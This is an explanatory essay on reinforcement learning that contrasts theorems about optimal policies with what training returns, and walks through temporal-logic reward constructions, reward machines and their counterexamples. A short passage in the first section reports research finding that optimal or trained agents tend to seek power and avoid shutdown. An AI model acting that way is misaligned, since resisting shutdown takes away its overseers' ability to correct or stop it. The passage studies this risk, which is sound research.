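# Why guarantees about optimal policies say little about the policies training finds

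## Policies, rewards and the step from "optimal" to "trained"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, which is a number that the program receives after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward usually stands in for what the designer actually wants, such as a robot that delivers parcels without falling down the stairs, and researchers have worked hard to prove that particular rewards are good stand-ins. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the typical theorem is that every policy that earns the maximum reward behaves as intended.

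Training, however, returns one policy, which may earn less than the maximum. Whether the theorem covers that policy depends on the training algorithm, the length of the run and how the program stores what it has learned, none of which appear in the theorem.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts without P and can only try actions and record what follows.

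Suppose a courier robot is in a hall with a parcel for the office upstairs. If it takes the stairs, it reaches the office in one time step with probability 0.9, and otherwise falls and stays where it fell. If it takes the ramp, it always reaches the office in three time steps. There are five states (hall, lower ramp, upper ramp, office, fallen), and the robot has a choice only in the hall. The reward is 1 on arrival at the office and 0 at every other time step.

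The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and gives early rewards more weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

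The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In the hall, the stairs have a Q-value of 0.9 and the ramp has a Q-value of γ², because the reward arrives on the third step. At γ = 0.99 the ramp's Q-value is 0.98, so the optimal policy takes the ramp. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.81, so the optimal policy takes the stairs and one robot in ten falls. The optimal choice switches at γ = √0.9, about 0.949. Above that value, we can prove a small theorem: every optimal policy reaches the office with certainty.

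### Two ways to train

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each pair of state and action. After each step it moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learned policy takes the action with the highest entry. If every pair keeps receiving updates forever and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges with probability 1 to the Q-values of an optimal policy. A short run can still produce a suboptimal policy. Suppose the courier's entry for the ramp is already correct at 0.98, the entry for the stairs is the average result so far, and the robot has tried the stairs five times. The probability that all five attempts succeeded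 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they did, the entry for the stairs is 1, and the learned policy takes the stairs. After forty attempts, the chance of this mistake is about 1.5%.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The designer writes the policy as a function of parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm uses sampled runs to estimate how the expected return J(θ) changes with each parameter. It then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the estimated return: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ). The policy usually converts scores into action probabilities, none of which is exactly zero. If p is the courier's probability of taking the stairs at γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.9p + 0.98(1 − p). Each step along the exact gradient therefore lowers p, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Training never produces an optimal policy unless someone replaces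 the final policy with one that always takes its most likely action. For the courier, the difference from an optimal policy soon becomes negligible.

### Tasks written in temporal logic

A single number per step is an awkward way to express "first this, then that, and never the other". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems, is a formal language for statements about infinite runs. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Two tasks from *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which robots move among coloured regions, show how they work.

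The first task is a delivery with a forbidden zone:

¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow))

The robot must avoid green until it reaches blue or magenta, and from then on avoid green until it reaches yellow. "Until" means that the condition on its left must hold at every step before the condition on its right comes true, and that the condition on its right must eventually come true. A robot that avoids green forever but never reaches the required colours therefore fails the task.

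The other task is a patrol:

G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta)

"Always eventually blue" means that at every point in the run the robot will visit blue again, so it visits blue infinitely often. It must do the same with green and never enter yellow or magenta. The order of the operators matters. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the task of swinging up a pendulum as F G up, "eventually always up", which means the pendulum may fall for a while but must stay upright from some moment on.

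Each run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under it satisfies the formula. For the formula "F office", the courier's ramp policy has satisfaction probability 1 and the stairs policy 0.9. Satisfaction probability involves no discounting, so arrival on the thousandth step counts as much as arrival on the first. The ramp policy is therefore better by this measure, even though the stairs policy has the higher expected discounted reward at γ = 0.9.

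### The inference

Designers turn such formulas into rewards by several constructions, usually with a proof attached. To get from the proof to a conclusion about a trained system takes three lines, where R is the reward and P is the desired property (for instance, the highest achievable satisfaction probability):

1. Every optimal policy for R has property P.
2. Training on R returns an optimal policy.
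3. So the trained policy has P.

The argument is valid. Its premises, though, belong to different subjects and need different proofs.

Premise 1 is a theorem about the reward, and Alur and colleagues give it an exact form. An "optimality preserving" translation takes the states, actions, labels and specification and produces a new objective, such as a reward. For every possible transition function, all optimal policies for the new objective must also be optimal for the original specification. The translation has to work for every transition function because the designer does not know the true one. The courier's reward fails this standard even at γ = 0.99. In a building where the stairs fail only once in a hundred attempts, the stairs are worth 0.99 and the ramp 0.98, so the optimal policy takes the stairs. The definition does not involve an algorithm, samples or training time, so someone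 could prove such a theorem about a reward that is never used in training. The theorem would put no limit on what non-optimal policies do.

Premise 2 is a claim about a learning algorithm. Alur and colleagues treat an algorithm as a process that outputs its current best guess after every step, which yields a random sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. For Q-learning with discounted rewards, the expected return of πₙ approaches the maximum as n grows, with probability 1. This is close to premise 2 but weaker, because a real run stops at some n. The result also depends on conditions, and the Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point about convergence theorems in general. Its example, value iteration, keeps a table of value estimates for each state, which is impractical for a robot that steers by camera images.

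Papers on LTL rewards often don't separate the two premises. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) presents a reward structure and a discounting mechanism that, with the help of standard algorithms, "efficiently learns the optimal policy". The design of the reward can secure premise 1, but "learns" also requires premise 2, which depends on the convergence theorem of whichever algorithm is used. A thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), words the claim more carefully, saying that its algorithm converges to the optimal policy "with the appropriate hyperparameters", which someone has to choose before training. In a finite MDP, with a table and unlimited training, the reward and convergence theorems together establish the conclusion in the limit. A reader who remembers only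 "optimality guarantee" may wrongly apply it to a neural network trained for a short time.

The same step comes up when P is unwelcome. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. This theorem supplies premise 1. Turner and Tadepalli later pointed out that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They therefore proved a result for a wider range of decision rules, from optimal to random, provided that the rule is retargetable (roughly, that changing its parameters can redirect it towards other outcomes). This result broadens premise 1 so that premise 2 is no longer needed, but someone must still show that the trained system is retargetable in the required sense.

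Optimal policies are still worth studying. If the optimal policies for a reward are bad, better training brings the system closer to bad behaviour, and a designer would want to know that beforehand.

### Three kinds of guarantee

An optimality guarantee is about the set of optimal policies. For example, "For γ above 0.949, every optimal policy takes the ramp" is true of the courier whether or not anyone trains it.

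A guarantee about the algorithm's output covers πₙ, the policy that exists after n steps. Such guarantees vary in strength. Convergence in the limit allows any behaviour during the first billion steps, whereas under a PAC guarantee the policy is nearly optimal, with high probability, after a stated number of samples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) study tasks of the form "eventually reach the goal" and give an algorithm that works in stages. They prove that, with probability 1, it produces only optimal policies after some finite stage, which is stronger than ordinary convergence. At stage k, the algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess for the smallest non-zero transition probability, its allowed error and its allowed failure probability.

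The timing of that stage depends on the true smallest transition probability and on the gap between the best policies and the rest. For the courier, both numbers are 0.1. The first power of one half below 0.1 is 1/16, so from stage 4 onwards each stage returns the ramp policy with probability at least 15/16, and this bound rises with each stage. But the person running the training does not know these numbers, so they cannot tell that they need to wait for stage 4. Palasamudram and colleagues state explicitly that they use these thresholds in the proof and never as inputs to the algorithm.

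The remaining kind of guarantee covers one particular policy, however training produced it. Fixing the policy removes all choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with set probabilities. A program can use those probabilities to calculate how likely the chain is to satisfy a formula. The 2026 thesis takes a similar approach, evaluating its methods with the model checker PRISM. If training has produced a policy that sends the courier by the stairs, the calculation for "F office" returns 0.9, without relying on either premise of the inference. The result holds only for that policy in that model of the building, so anyone who trains the robot further has to run the check again.

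### Where premise 2 can fail

Training may return a policy with nearly maximal reward, but this does not guarantee a nearly maximal probability of satisfying the formula. Gradient steps may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change to its parameters improves even though a better policy exists further away. Function approximation, which replaces the table with a parameterised function such as a neural network, may make the optimal policy unattainable or invalidate the convergence proof. Training is also always finite, and Yang and colleagues proved that for any formula that cannot be decided in a fixed number of steps, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unconstrained environment. Even if training returns an optimal policy, several policies may share the maximum reward, and the one returned may not behave as the designer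 hoped.

Even if premise 2 is true, it can leave behaviour open in situations that did not occur in training. An optimal policy maximises the expected return from the initial state, and situations that never arise don't affect that return. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour on the training data is optimal, and supposes that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from that set. It concludes that an agent choosing between shutting down and carrying on in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown. The key step is a proof that one can redirect the agent away from shutdown without changing any reward it received in training. The forecast about shutdown depends heavily on the uniform draw, which is a strong assumption because a training procedure may well favour some goals over others.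 Even without that assumption, two policies can both be exactly optimal on everything that happened in training and still behave differently in a new situation.

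## How temporal-logic specifications are turned into rewards

A reward arrives after every step, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite run. A robot's patrol record, however long, cannot show whether the robot will keep returning to its station forever, so there is no obvious step at which to give the reward. Most researchers therefore translate the formula into an automaton that follows the run step by step, and give a reward when the automaton makes a certain kind of move. If the reward is designed correctly, premise 1 of the inference holds, which says that every optimal policy has the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Researchers took several attempts to find a correct design, and a claim made for one early design turned out to be false.

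### From the formula to the product process

Many later designs build on or react to a construction from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018). (ω-regular properties are a class of properties of infinite runs that includes everything LTL can express.) The construction first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states. At each step, the automaton reads which labels hold in the environment, such as "office" or "green", and updates its state accordingly. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it makes accepting transitions infinitely often.

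The automaton for "always eventually station" needs only one state, and the transition from that state back to itself is accepting whenever the robot is at the station. The automaton for a patrol between yellow and red that must avoid blue needs more states, because its state has to record which colour comes next. It also needs a trap state, which it enters if the robot reaches blue and can never leave.

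"Eventually always yellow" is harder. Suppose a deterministic automaton, one with exactly one possible move for each label, accepted exactly the runs that satisfy this formula. After any history, a long enough stretch of yellow would have to produce an accepting transition. We could then insert a different label just after each accepting transition and return to yellow until the next one. The resulting run would never settle in yellow, but the automaton would make infinitely many accepting transitions on it and so accept a run that violates the formula.

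The usual remedy is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can guess before it starts accepting but has no choices afterwards. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows a three-state example for "eventually always yellow". The automaton can stay in state 0 for any number of steps before it jumps to state 1. The jump is a guess that the robot will stay in yellow from then on. State 1 is accepting, and the first step outside yellow sends the automaton to a trap state. Automata with unrestricted guessing would not work here, because the right guess can depend on events that have not happened yet.

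The next step is to run the environment and the automaton side by side. A state of this product process is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. When the robot takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ with its usual probability P(s, a, s′), and the automaton moves from q to the state determined by the labels of s. A jump becomes an extra action that changes q and leaves s alone, so the policy chooses when to jump. A policy that depends only on the current pair is enough, since q holds everything the robot needs to remember about its past.

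Products can get large. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot on a small grid that has to check on a baby, return to its charger, and tell an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton for this task has 47 states and the product has 940.

If the automaton accepts a run of the product, the run satisfies the formula, so a policy's acceptance probability is never higher than its satisfaction probability. It can be lower, because a policy may jump too early and cause the automaton to reject a run that satisfies the formula. But some policy on the product that chooses one fixed action in each pair has an acceptance probability equal to the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve in the original environment. A designer can therefore set the formula aside and maximise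 the probability of infinitely many accepting transitions.

### A sink that pays

The robot needs a reward after each step, but whether a run is accepted depends on it making infinitely many accepting transitions. Hahn and colleagues therefore add a sink to the product, a new state that the run never leaves. After each accepting transition, the run goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ, where ζ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. The robot earns 1 at every step in the sink and 0 everywhere else, so its long-run average reward is 1 if it reaches the sink and 0 if it doesn't. The expected average reward of a policy is therefore its probability of reaching the sink.

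A training program can do all this without knowing the transition probabilities. It runs the environment as usual and tosses a biased coin at each accepting transition.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions has infinitely many chances to reach the sink, so it does so with probability 1. A run with only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. At ζ = 0.99, this is 1% for one accepting transition and 63% for a hundred. The reward is therefore too high for runs that make accepting transitions for a while and then fail. The proof has to show that this excess is too small to change which policy is best.

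### The proof

A policy that chooses one fixed action in each state of the product turns the product into a finite Markov chain. With probability 1, a run of this chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If this group contains an accepting transition, the run makes that transition infinitely often and the automaton accepts. Otherwise, the automaton rejects. Let a be the probability of acceptance in the original product, and p the probability of reaching the sink in the modified one.

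Accepted runs all reach the sink, so p is at least a. Any excess comes from runs that were heading for a rejecting group and fell into the sink on the way. If such a run makes k accepting transitions before it arrives, its chance of falling in is 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ) because each coin toss adds at most 1 − ζ. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before a run reaches its final group. This number is finite, because a finite Markov chain takes a finite time on average to get there. Averaging over runs gives

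a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f

Now compare policies. There are finitely many of this kind. Let a₁ be the acceptance probability of the best one, and let δ be the gap between a₁ and the best of the policies that fall short of it. Let f_max be the largest value of f for any policy and any starting state. Choose ζ close enough to 1 that (1 − ζ)f_max is less than δ. Then every policy that falls short satisfies

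p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f < a + δ ≤ a₁ ≤ p₁

where p₁ is the best policy's probability of reaching the sink. A policy that falls short therefore never has the highest probability of reaching the sink. Whichever policy does have it maximises acceptance, and so it also maximises the satisfaction probability of the formula.

If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, every ζ works. An optimal policy then reaches the sink with probability 1, so it has no chance of ending in a rejecting group, from which the sink is unreachable. In practice, Q-learning can still go wrong with a low ζ, as one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments shows.

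### A threshold that depends on the unknown

Outside that special case, the designer needs δ and f_max to choose ζ, and both depend on the transition probabilities the robot is supposed to learn.

Suppose the courier must visit a charging station again and again, and its only choice is between two routes. On the north route, it gets stuck before its first visit with probability 0.1, and otherwise patrols forever. On the south route, it always reaches the station, but after each visit it breaks down for good with probability 0.01. The satisfaction probability is 0.9 for the north route and 0 for the south route, where the courier is certain to break down eventually.

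In the modified process, the north route leads to the sink with probability 0.9 for any ζ, and the south route does so with probability (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ). At ζ = 0.9 the south route's probability is 0.92, so the optimal policy goes south, and every run would fail in the real building. At ζ = 0.99 it is 0.50, so the optimal policy goes north. The south route makes 100 accepting transitions on average before the breakdown, so the theorem guarantees the right answer for ζ above 1 − 0.9/100 = 0.991.

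Now suppose the south route is better built, so the robot breaks down after one visit in a thousand. At ζ = 0.99 the south route leads to the sink with probability 0.91, and the optimal policy goes south again. Fifty visits without a breakdown are weak evidence of which of the two buildings the robot is in.

The designer could choose an extreme value to be safe, and Alur and colleagues report that people do set the parameter to some large default. But the closer ζ is to 1, the rarer the reward. At ζ = 0.9999, the robot makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it enters the sink. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* argues that earlier proofs mostly show that suitable parameters exist, or give needlessly strict bounds on them. It augments the product with a counter of accepting visits and derives better bounds,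 though these also require some knowledge of the environment.

### Rewards that pay for frequency

Hahn and colleagues were responding to a more direct reward that Sadigh and colleagues had proposed in 2014, based on a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each consisting of a bad set and a good set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run makes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a separate reward function, with a positive reward for good transitions and a penalty for bad ones. They claimed that if any policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then under at least one of these reward functions every optimal policy does too, provided that the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

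Hahn and colleagues refute this with a world of four cells arranged in a square. In each cell the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. Its task is to settle forever in either of the two cells next to its starting corner, without ever entering the opposite corner. It can do this by going once and then resting.

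Each Rabin pair, however, covers only one of the two acceptable cells, and the robot gets no reward for resting in the other. The optimal policy therefore leaves that cell and tries again, which may take the robot into the forbidden corner. It reaches the rewarded cell safely with probability 1/(2 − p) under one reward and 1/(1 + p) under the other. At p = ½ both probabilities are two thirds, so a robot trained perfectly on either reward would fail in a third of its runs, although another policy would succeed with certainty.

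The problem also occurs when there is only one pair. Hahn and colleagues' other counterexample has a single pair with an empty bad set, which makes it an ordinary deterministic Büchi automaton. The robot must visit green cells infinitely often and avoid blue ones. One action guarantees this. The other leads with probability p to a place where the robot can collect rewards more often, and otherwise to a blue cell. When p is above ½, the policy with the highest average reward takes the second action, because every visit to a green cell earns a reward, even though the formula requires only that the visits continue forever, however rarely.

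Voloshin and colleagues work through an example of the same shape with discounting. Action A leads to an accepting state that the robot then revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that it revisits at every step, and otherwise to a trap. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, a policy that chooses A with probability β has the expected return

β/(1 − γ²) + (1 − β)α/(1 − γ)

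B therefore earns more than A whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ), which is slightly more than ½ for γ near 1. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, A is worth about 50 and B 60, so the optimal policy takes B and fails in four runs out of ten.

Raising γ was enough to make the optimal policy safe in the previous section's courier example, but here it makes the problem slightly worse, because the threshold for gambling falls towards ½ as γ approaches 1. The average reward per step is ½ for A and α for B, whatever the value of γ.

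### Discounting visits instead of time

Voloshin and colleagues' remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only at accepting states. The robot still earns 1 for each visit to an accepting state, and each visit multiplies all later rewards by γ. The first visit is therefore worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², no matter how long the robot takes between visits.

A run with infinitely many accepting visits then earns 1/(1 − γ), and a run with k visits earns (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). In the example, A is worth 100 and B is worth 60 at γ = 0.99. A correctly ranks above B for every α below 1.

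Multiplying these returns by 1 − γ gives 1 for a successful run and 1 − γᵏ for a run that fails after k visits. These are the probabilities of reaching Hahn and colleagues' sink when ζ = γ. Setting aside that one scheme marks transitions and the other marks states, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Eventual discounting therefore also overvalues policies that make many visits before failing, and γ has to be high enough to compensate.

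Voloshin and colleagues show that the policy that is optimal under eventual discounting has a satisfaction probability within 2m·log(1/γ) of the best possible, where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failing runs. For the courier's south route with a breakdown probability of 0.01, m is 100. At γ = 0.9999 the bound is 0.02, which is small enough to separate a satisfaction probability of 0.9 from one of 0. This is more informative than knowing only that some threshold exists, but a designer who doesn't know m still can't tell how good the guarantee is. If there are infinitely many policies, m can be infinite, because there may be policies that patrol for arbitrarily long before failing.

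Leaving most steps undiscounted also causes trouble for Q-learning. In a loop of states with no reward or discounting, each entry in the table moves towards the best entry for the next state, so the update rule leaves any constant value around the loop unchanged. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if every entry starts at 1, Q-learning can never lower any of them. They were criticizing the sink construction, which also has no discounting.

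Bozkurt and colleagues' own scheme, published four years before eventual discounting, uses two discount factors. In accepting states the robot receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states it receives no reward and the discount factor is γ, which is also below 1 but much closer to it. The ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must go to 0 as γ goes to 1. They prove that the value of every state under a fixed policy then approaches the policy's satisfaction probability from that state. Since there are finitely many policies to consider, the optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability when γ is above some threshold γ′.

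A short calculation shows how the two factors interact. If the robot circles forever and spends n ordinary steps between accepting visits, the value v of the accepting state satisfies v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ v, so

v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ)

In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A robot that returns every second step then has a value of 0.999, so in the example with actions A and B, the optimal policy takes A unless B succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The value falls to 0.91 if the robot needs 100 ordinary steps between visits, and to 0.50 if it needs 1,000. In the latter case, a quick patrol that works 60% of the time would have a higher value than a slow one that never fails. These parameters therefore suit small grids like those in the experiments, but not large buildings. In one of the grids, the shortest route to a safe resting place carried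 a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 training runs the robot took a longer route that avoided the risk.

The two families of schemes are closely related. Alur and colleagues prove that any problem with different discount factors in different states is equivalent to one with a single discount factor and a sink that gives no reward. The run is more likely to enter this sink from states with heavier discounting, and the rewards elsewhere are rescaled to match. With Bozkurt and colleagues' numbers, the robot would enter the sink with a probability of about 1% at each visit to an accepting state.

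### What translation can and cannot achieve

All these guarantees let the parameter depend on the environment. But an optimality-preserving reward would have to work for every transition function. Alur and colleagues prove that with discounting, no such reward exists even for the simplest kind of task, "eventually reach the goal".

Their theorem covers reward machines, which are finite automata whose state determines the reward, so the reward can depend on past events. For a particular set of four environment states, and for any reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which some policy is optimal for the reward but not for reaching the goal.

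To see why, suppose the robot can either try for the goal at once or enter a waiting room, and the designer has already fixed the reward machine and the discount factor. If trying always succeeds and the waiting room has no exit, only trying reaches the goal, so trying must earn more by some margin ε. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t are together worth less than half of ε. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that trying occasionally fails and the waiting room has an exit to the goal that opens so rarely that the robot will almost certainly still be inside after t steps. Trying still earns more because the first t steps are nearly the same as before, even though only waiting now guarantees that the robot eventually reaches the goal.

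The proof does not depend on the machine being finite, so a reward with unlimited memory of the past would fail too. This failure may not always matter in practice, because the policy with the higher reward in the proof may reach the goal with probability only slightly below 1, which a designer might accept. The theorem rules out an exact guarantee for all environments, but the size of the loss varies between environments.

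Average rewards do better because delay does not affect them. For "eventually reach the goal", a machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot first reaches the goal. The long-run average is 1 if the robot ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected average reward equals the satisfaction probability, with no parameter to tune. For "always stay safe", the machine gives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

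Frequency is also a problem for "always eventually b", which requires b to be true infinitely often. Alur and colleagues show that no average-reward machine that takes only labels as input can handle this specification in every environment. Any such machine must give a higher average reward to a run in which b is always true than to one in which b is never true. But if b occurs rarely enough, though still infinitely often, the average is close to that of a run without b. If an agent must choose between rare visits to b for certain and constant visits with probability slightly below 1, the second option can therefore earn a higher expected average reward, even though it is less likely to satisfy the specification. They left open whether a machine that also takes states and actions as input could succeed.

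*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that temporal-logic specifications can be turned into average rewards, but first shows that the rewards must depend on memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives around elsewhere forever gets the same long-run average reward as a car that drives around elsewhere without ever visiting. So no reward that depends only on the current transition can separate success from failure, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A machine that counts visits solves the problem if it gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

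Their general construction works for every LTL formula. The machine tracks a Rabin automaton and records every transition so far. From this record it computes the sets of product states in which the robot could stay forever and satisfy the formula, and it prescribes one action for each state in such a set. While the robot is inside a set and follows the prescribed actions, it earns 1 per step. If it departs from them, it earns nothing until a new transition occurs and the machine recalculates. A patrol robot that visits its station once a year therefore earns as much as one that visits every minute.

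This machine needs no transition probabilities, because whether the robot can stay in a set forever depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The record may be incomplete at first, so a set with an undiscovered exit will look closed. But if the exit has any positive probability, a robot that stays long enough will eventually take it, and the record will then include it. A finite period of mistaken rewards does not affect a long-run average. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem for machines whose only input is labels, because this machine also takes states and actions as input.

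The machine needs a separate state for every possible record, so its size grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the Rabin automaton is enough.

Average rewards are also harder to learn from. The convergence proofs for the usual average-reward algorithms require that the robot can get from any state to any other, according to Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. An environment may have this property while its product with an automaton lacks it. In the petrol-station machine, for example, a car that has visited twice can never get back to having visited once. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this requirement, but it converges only in the limit.

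Kazemi and colleagues instead restrict the formulas. They consider tasks that no finite stretch of behaviour can permanently violate, such as patrols without forbidden zones, and build a reward machine for which the product keeps the required property. A robot can then learn in one continuous run, without being reset to the start. The restriction is serious because it excludes many safety requirements, such as "never enter green", which a single mistake violates for good.

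At best, theorems of this sort rule out rewards whose optimal policy is wrong. With Sadigh and colleagues' rewards, a perfectly trained robot in the four-cell world would fail in a third of its runs. A better algorithm, a longer run or a larger network could not help, because the failing policy earns the most reward. With the sink reward, every ζ works in the same world, because some policy there is certain to succeed. If a robot trained on that reward still enters the forbidden corner, the designer can rule out the reward's optimal policy as the cause and examine how the robot was trained.

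## What reward machines guarantee

A designer can also write a reward machine by hand, without starting from a formula. The machine then defines the task, so there is no translation to prove correct. Premise 2, that training on the machine's reward leads to an optimal policy, still has to be shown. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) studies four training methods. With a table of Q-values and unlimited training, three of them lead to an optimal policy, while the fourth can settle on a worse one however long it trains.

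### A machine for fetching coffee

A reward machine has a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states and two functions. The function δᵤ maps the current machine state and the events that have just occurred to the next machine state, and δᵣ gives the reward. In a "simple" reward machine, the reward depends only on the machine state and the events. In the general version, it can also depend on the environment's state and the action. A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) gives the events that occur when action a takes the environment from s to s′.

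Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example is an office laid out as a grid. A robot picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee machine's cell, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The reward machine for "fetch coffee, then deliver it, without breaking anything" has two ordinary states:

- In u₀ the robot has no coffee. A broken decoration ends the run with reward 0, and coffee moves the machine to u₁, also with reward 0.
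- In u₁ the robot has coffee. A broken decoration again ends the run with reward 0, and arrival at the office ends it with reward 1.

After any other event the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0.

The robot earns 1 for stepping into the office if it has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so its position alone does not determine the reward. The pair (s, u) determines it, because u records whether the robot has coffee. As in the product process of the previous section, the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the pairs form an ordinary MDP. A policy on the pairs has the same expected return in this MDP as in the original problem. Any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs also does so here, if the policy takes the machine's state as input.

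The reward is still discounted, so an optimal policy may take risks to save time, as the courier does on the stairs. At γ = 0.9, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their gridworlds, an optimal policy on a slippery floor would accept an almost 19% risk of breaking a decoration to save two steps. This trade-off disappears if every move succeeds.

### Reusing experience

The simplest method, the cross-product baseline, runs Q-learning on the pairs, with one table entry for each combination of s, u and a. It converges for the reason just given, but it can be slow because the robot learns nothing about delivering coffee until it has found some.

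Counterfactual experience for reward machines (CRM) removes this delay. After each real step from s to s′, the program works out what the reward machine would have done from each of its states and updates the table for all of them. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. The program records a step with reward 0 for u₀ and a delivery with reward 1 for u₁, although the robot has never carried coffee.

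The standard convergence proof for Q-learning also covers CRM, as long as every combination of pair and action keeps being updated. It applies because the environment's transitions don't depend on the machine state, so s′ has the correct distribution for the imagined pairs as well as the real one.

In the office, across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to perform all four test tasks optimally and far outperformed the baseline. Because of the extra updates, a run on a single task took 11.9 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

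Neither method keeps its guarantee when a neural network replaces the table, and the results vary more. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with six joints to go back and forth between two points, with a reward for each lap. With CRM, the robot averaged about nine laps in 1,000 steps. The baseline was no better than a random policy, even after 30 million training steps. A second task gave a large reward only at the end of a chain of five points. Relabelling creates few new rewards in this task, and CRM was unreliable. It reached the end in about 120 steps in only some runs.

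### Sub-tasks that ignore what comes next

The hierarchical method (HRM) trains a separate policy, called an option, for each arrow of the reward machine. Each option gets a bonus for making the machine take its arrow. A high-level policy chooses which option to run, and that option keeps control until the machine changes state.

Suppose the robot stands in a corridor with one coffee machine three steps to the west and another five steps to the east. The office is eight steps to the east. The best route is to go east and pick up coffee on the way, which takes eight steps. But the option for getting coffee receives its bonus as soon as the robot has coffee from either machine. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, going west is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the option and going east 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so it learns to go west, and more training makes it more likely to do so. The delivery then takes another eleven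 steps, fourteen in all. HRM's high-level policy can't correct this, because it can choose "get coffee" but not which machine to use.

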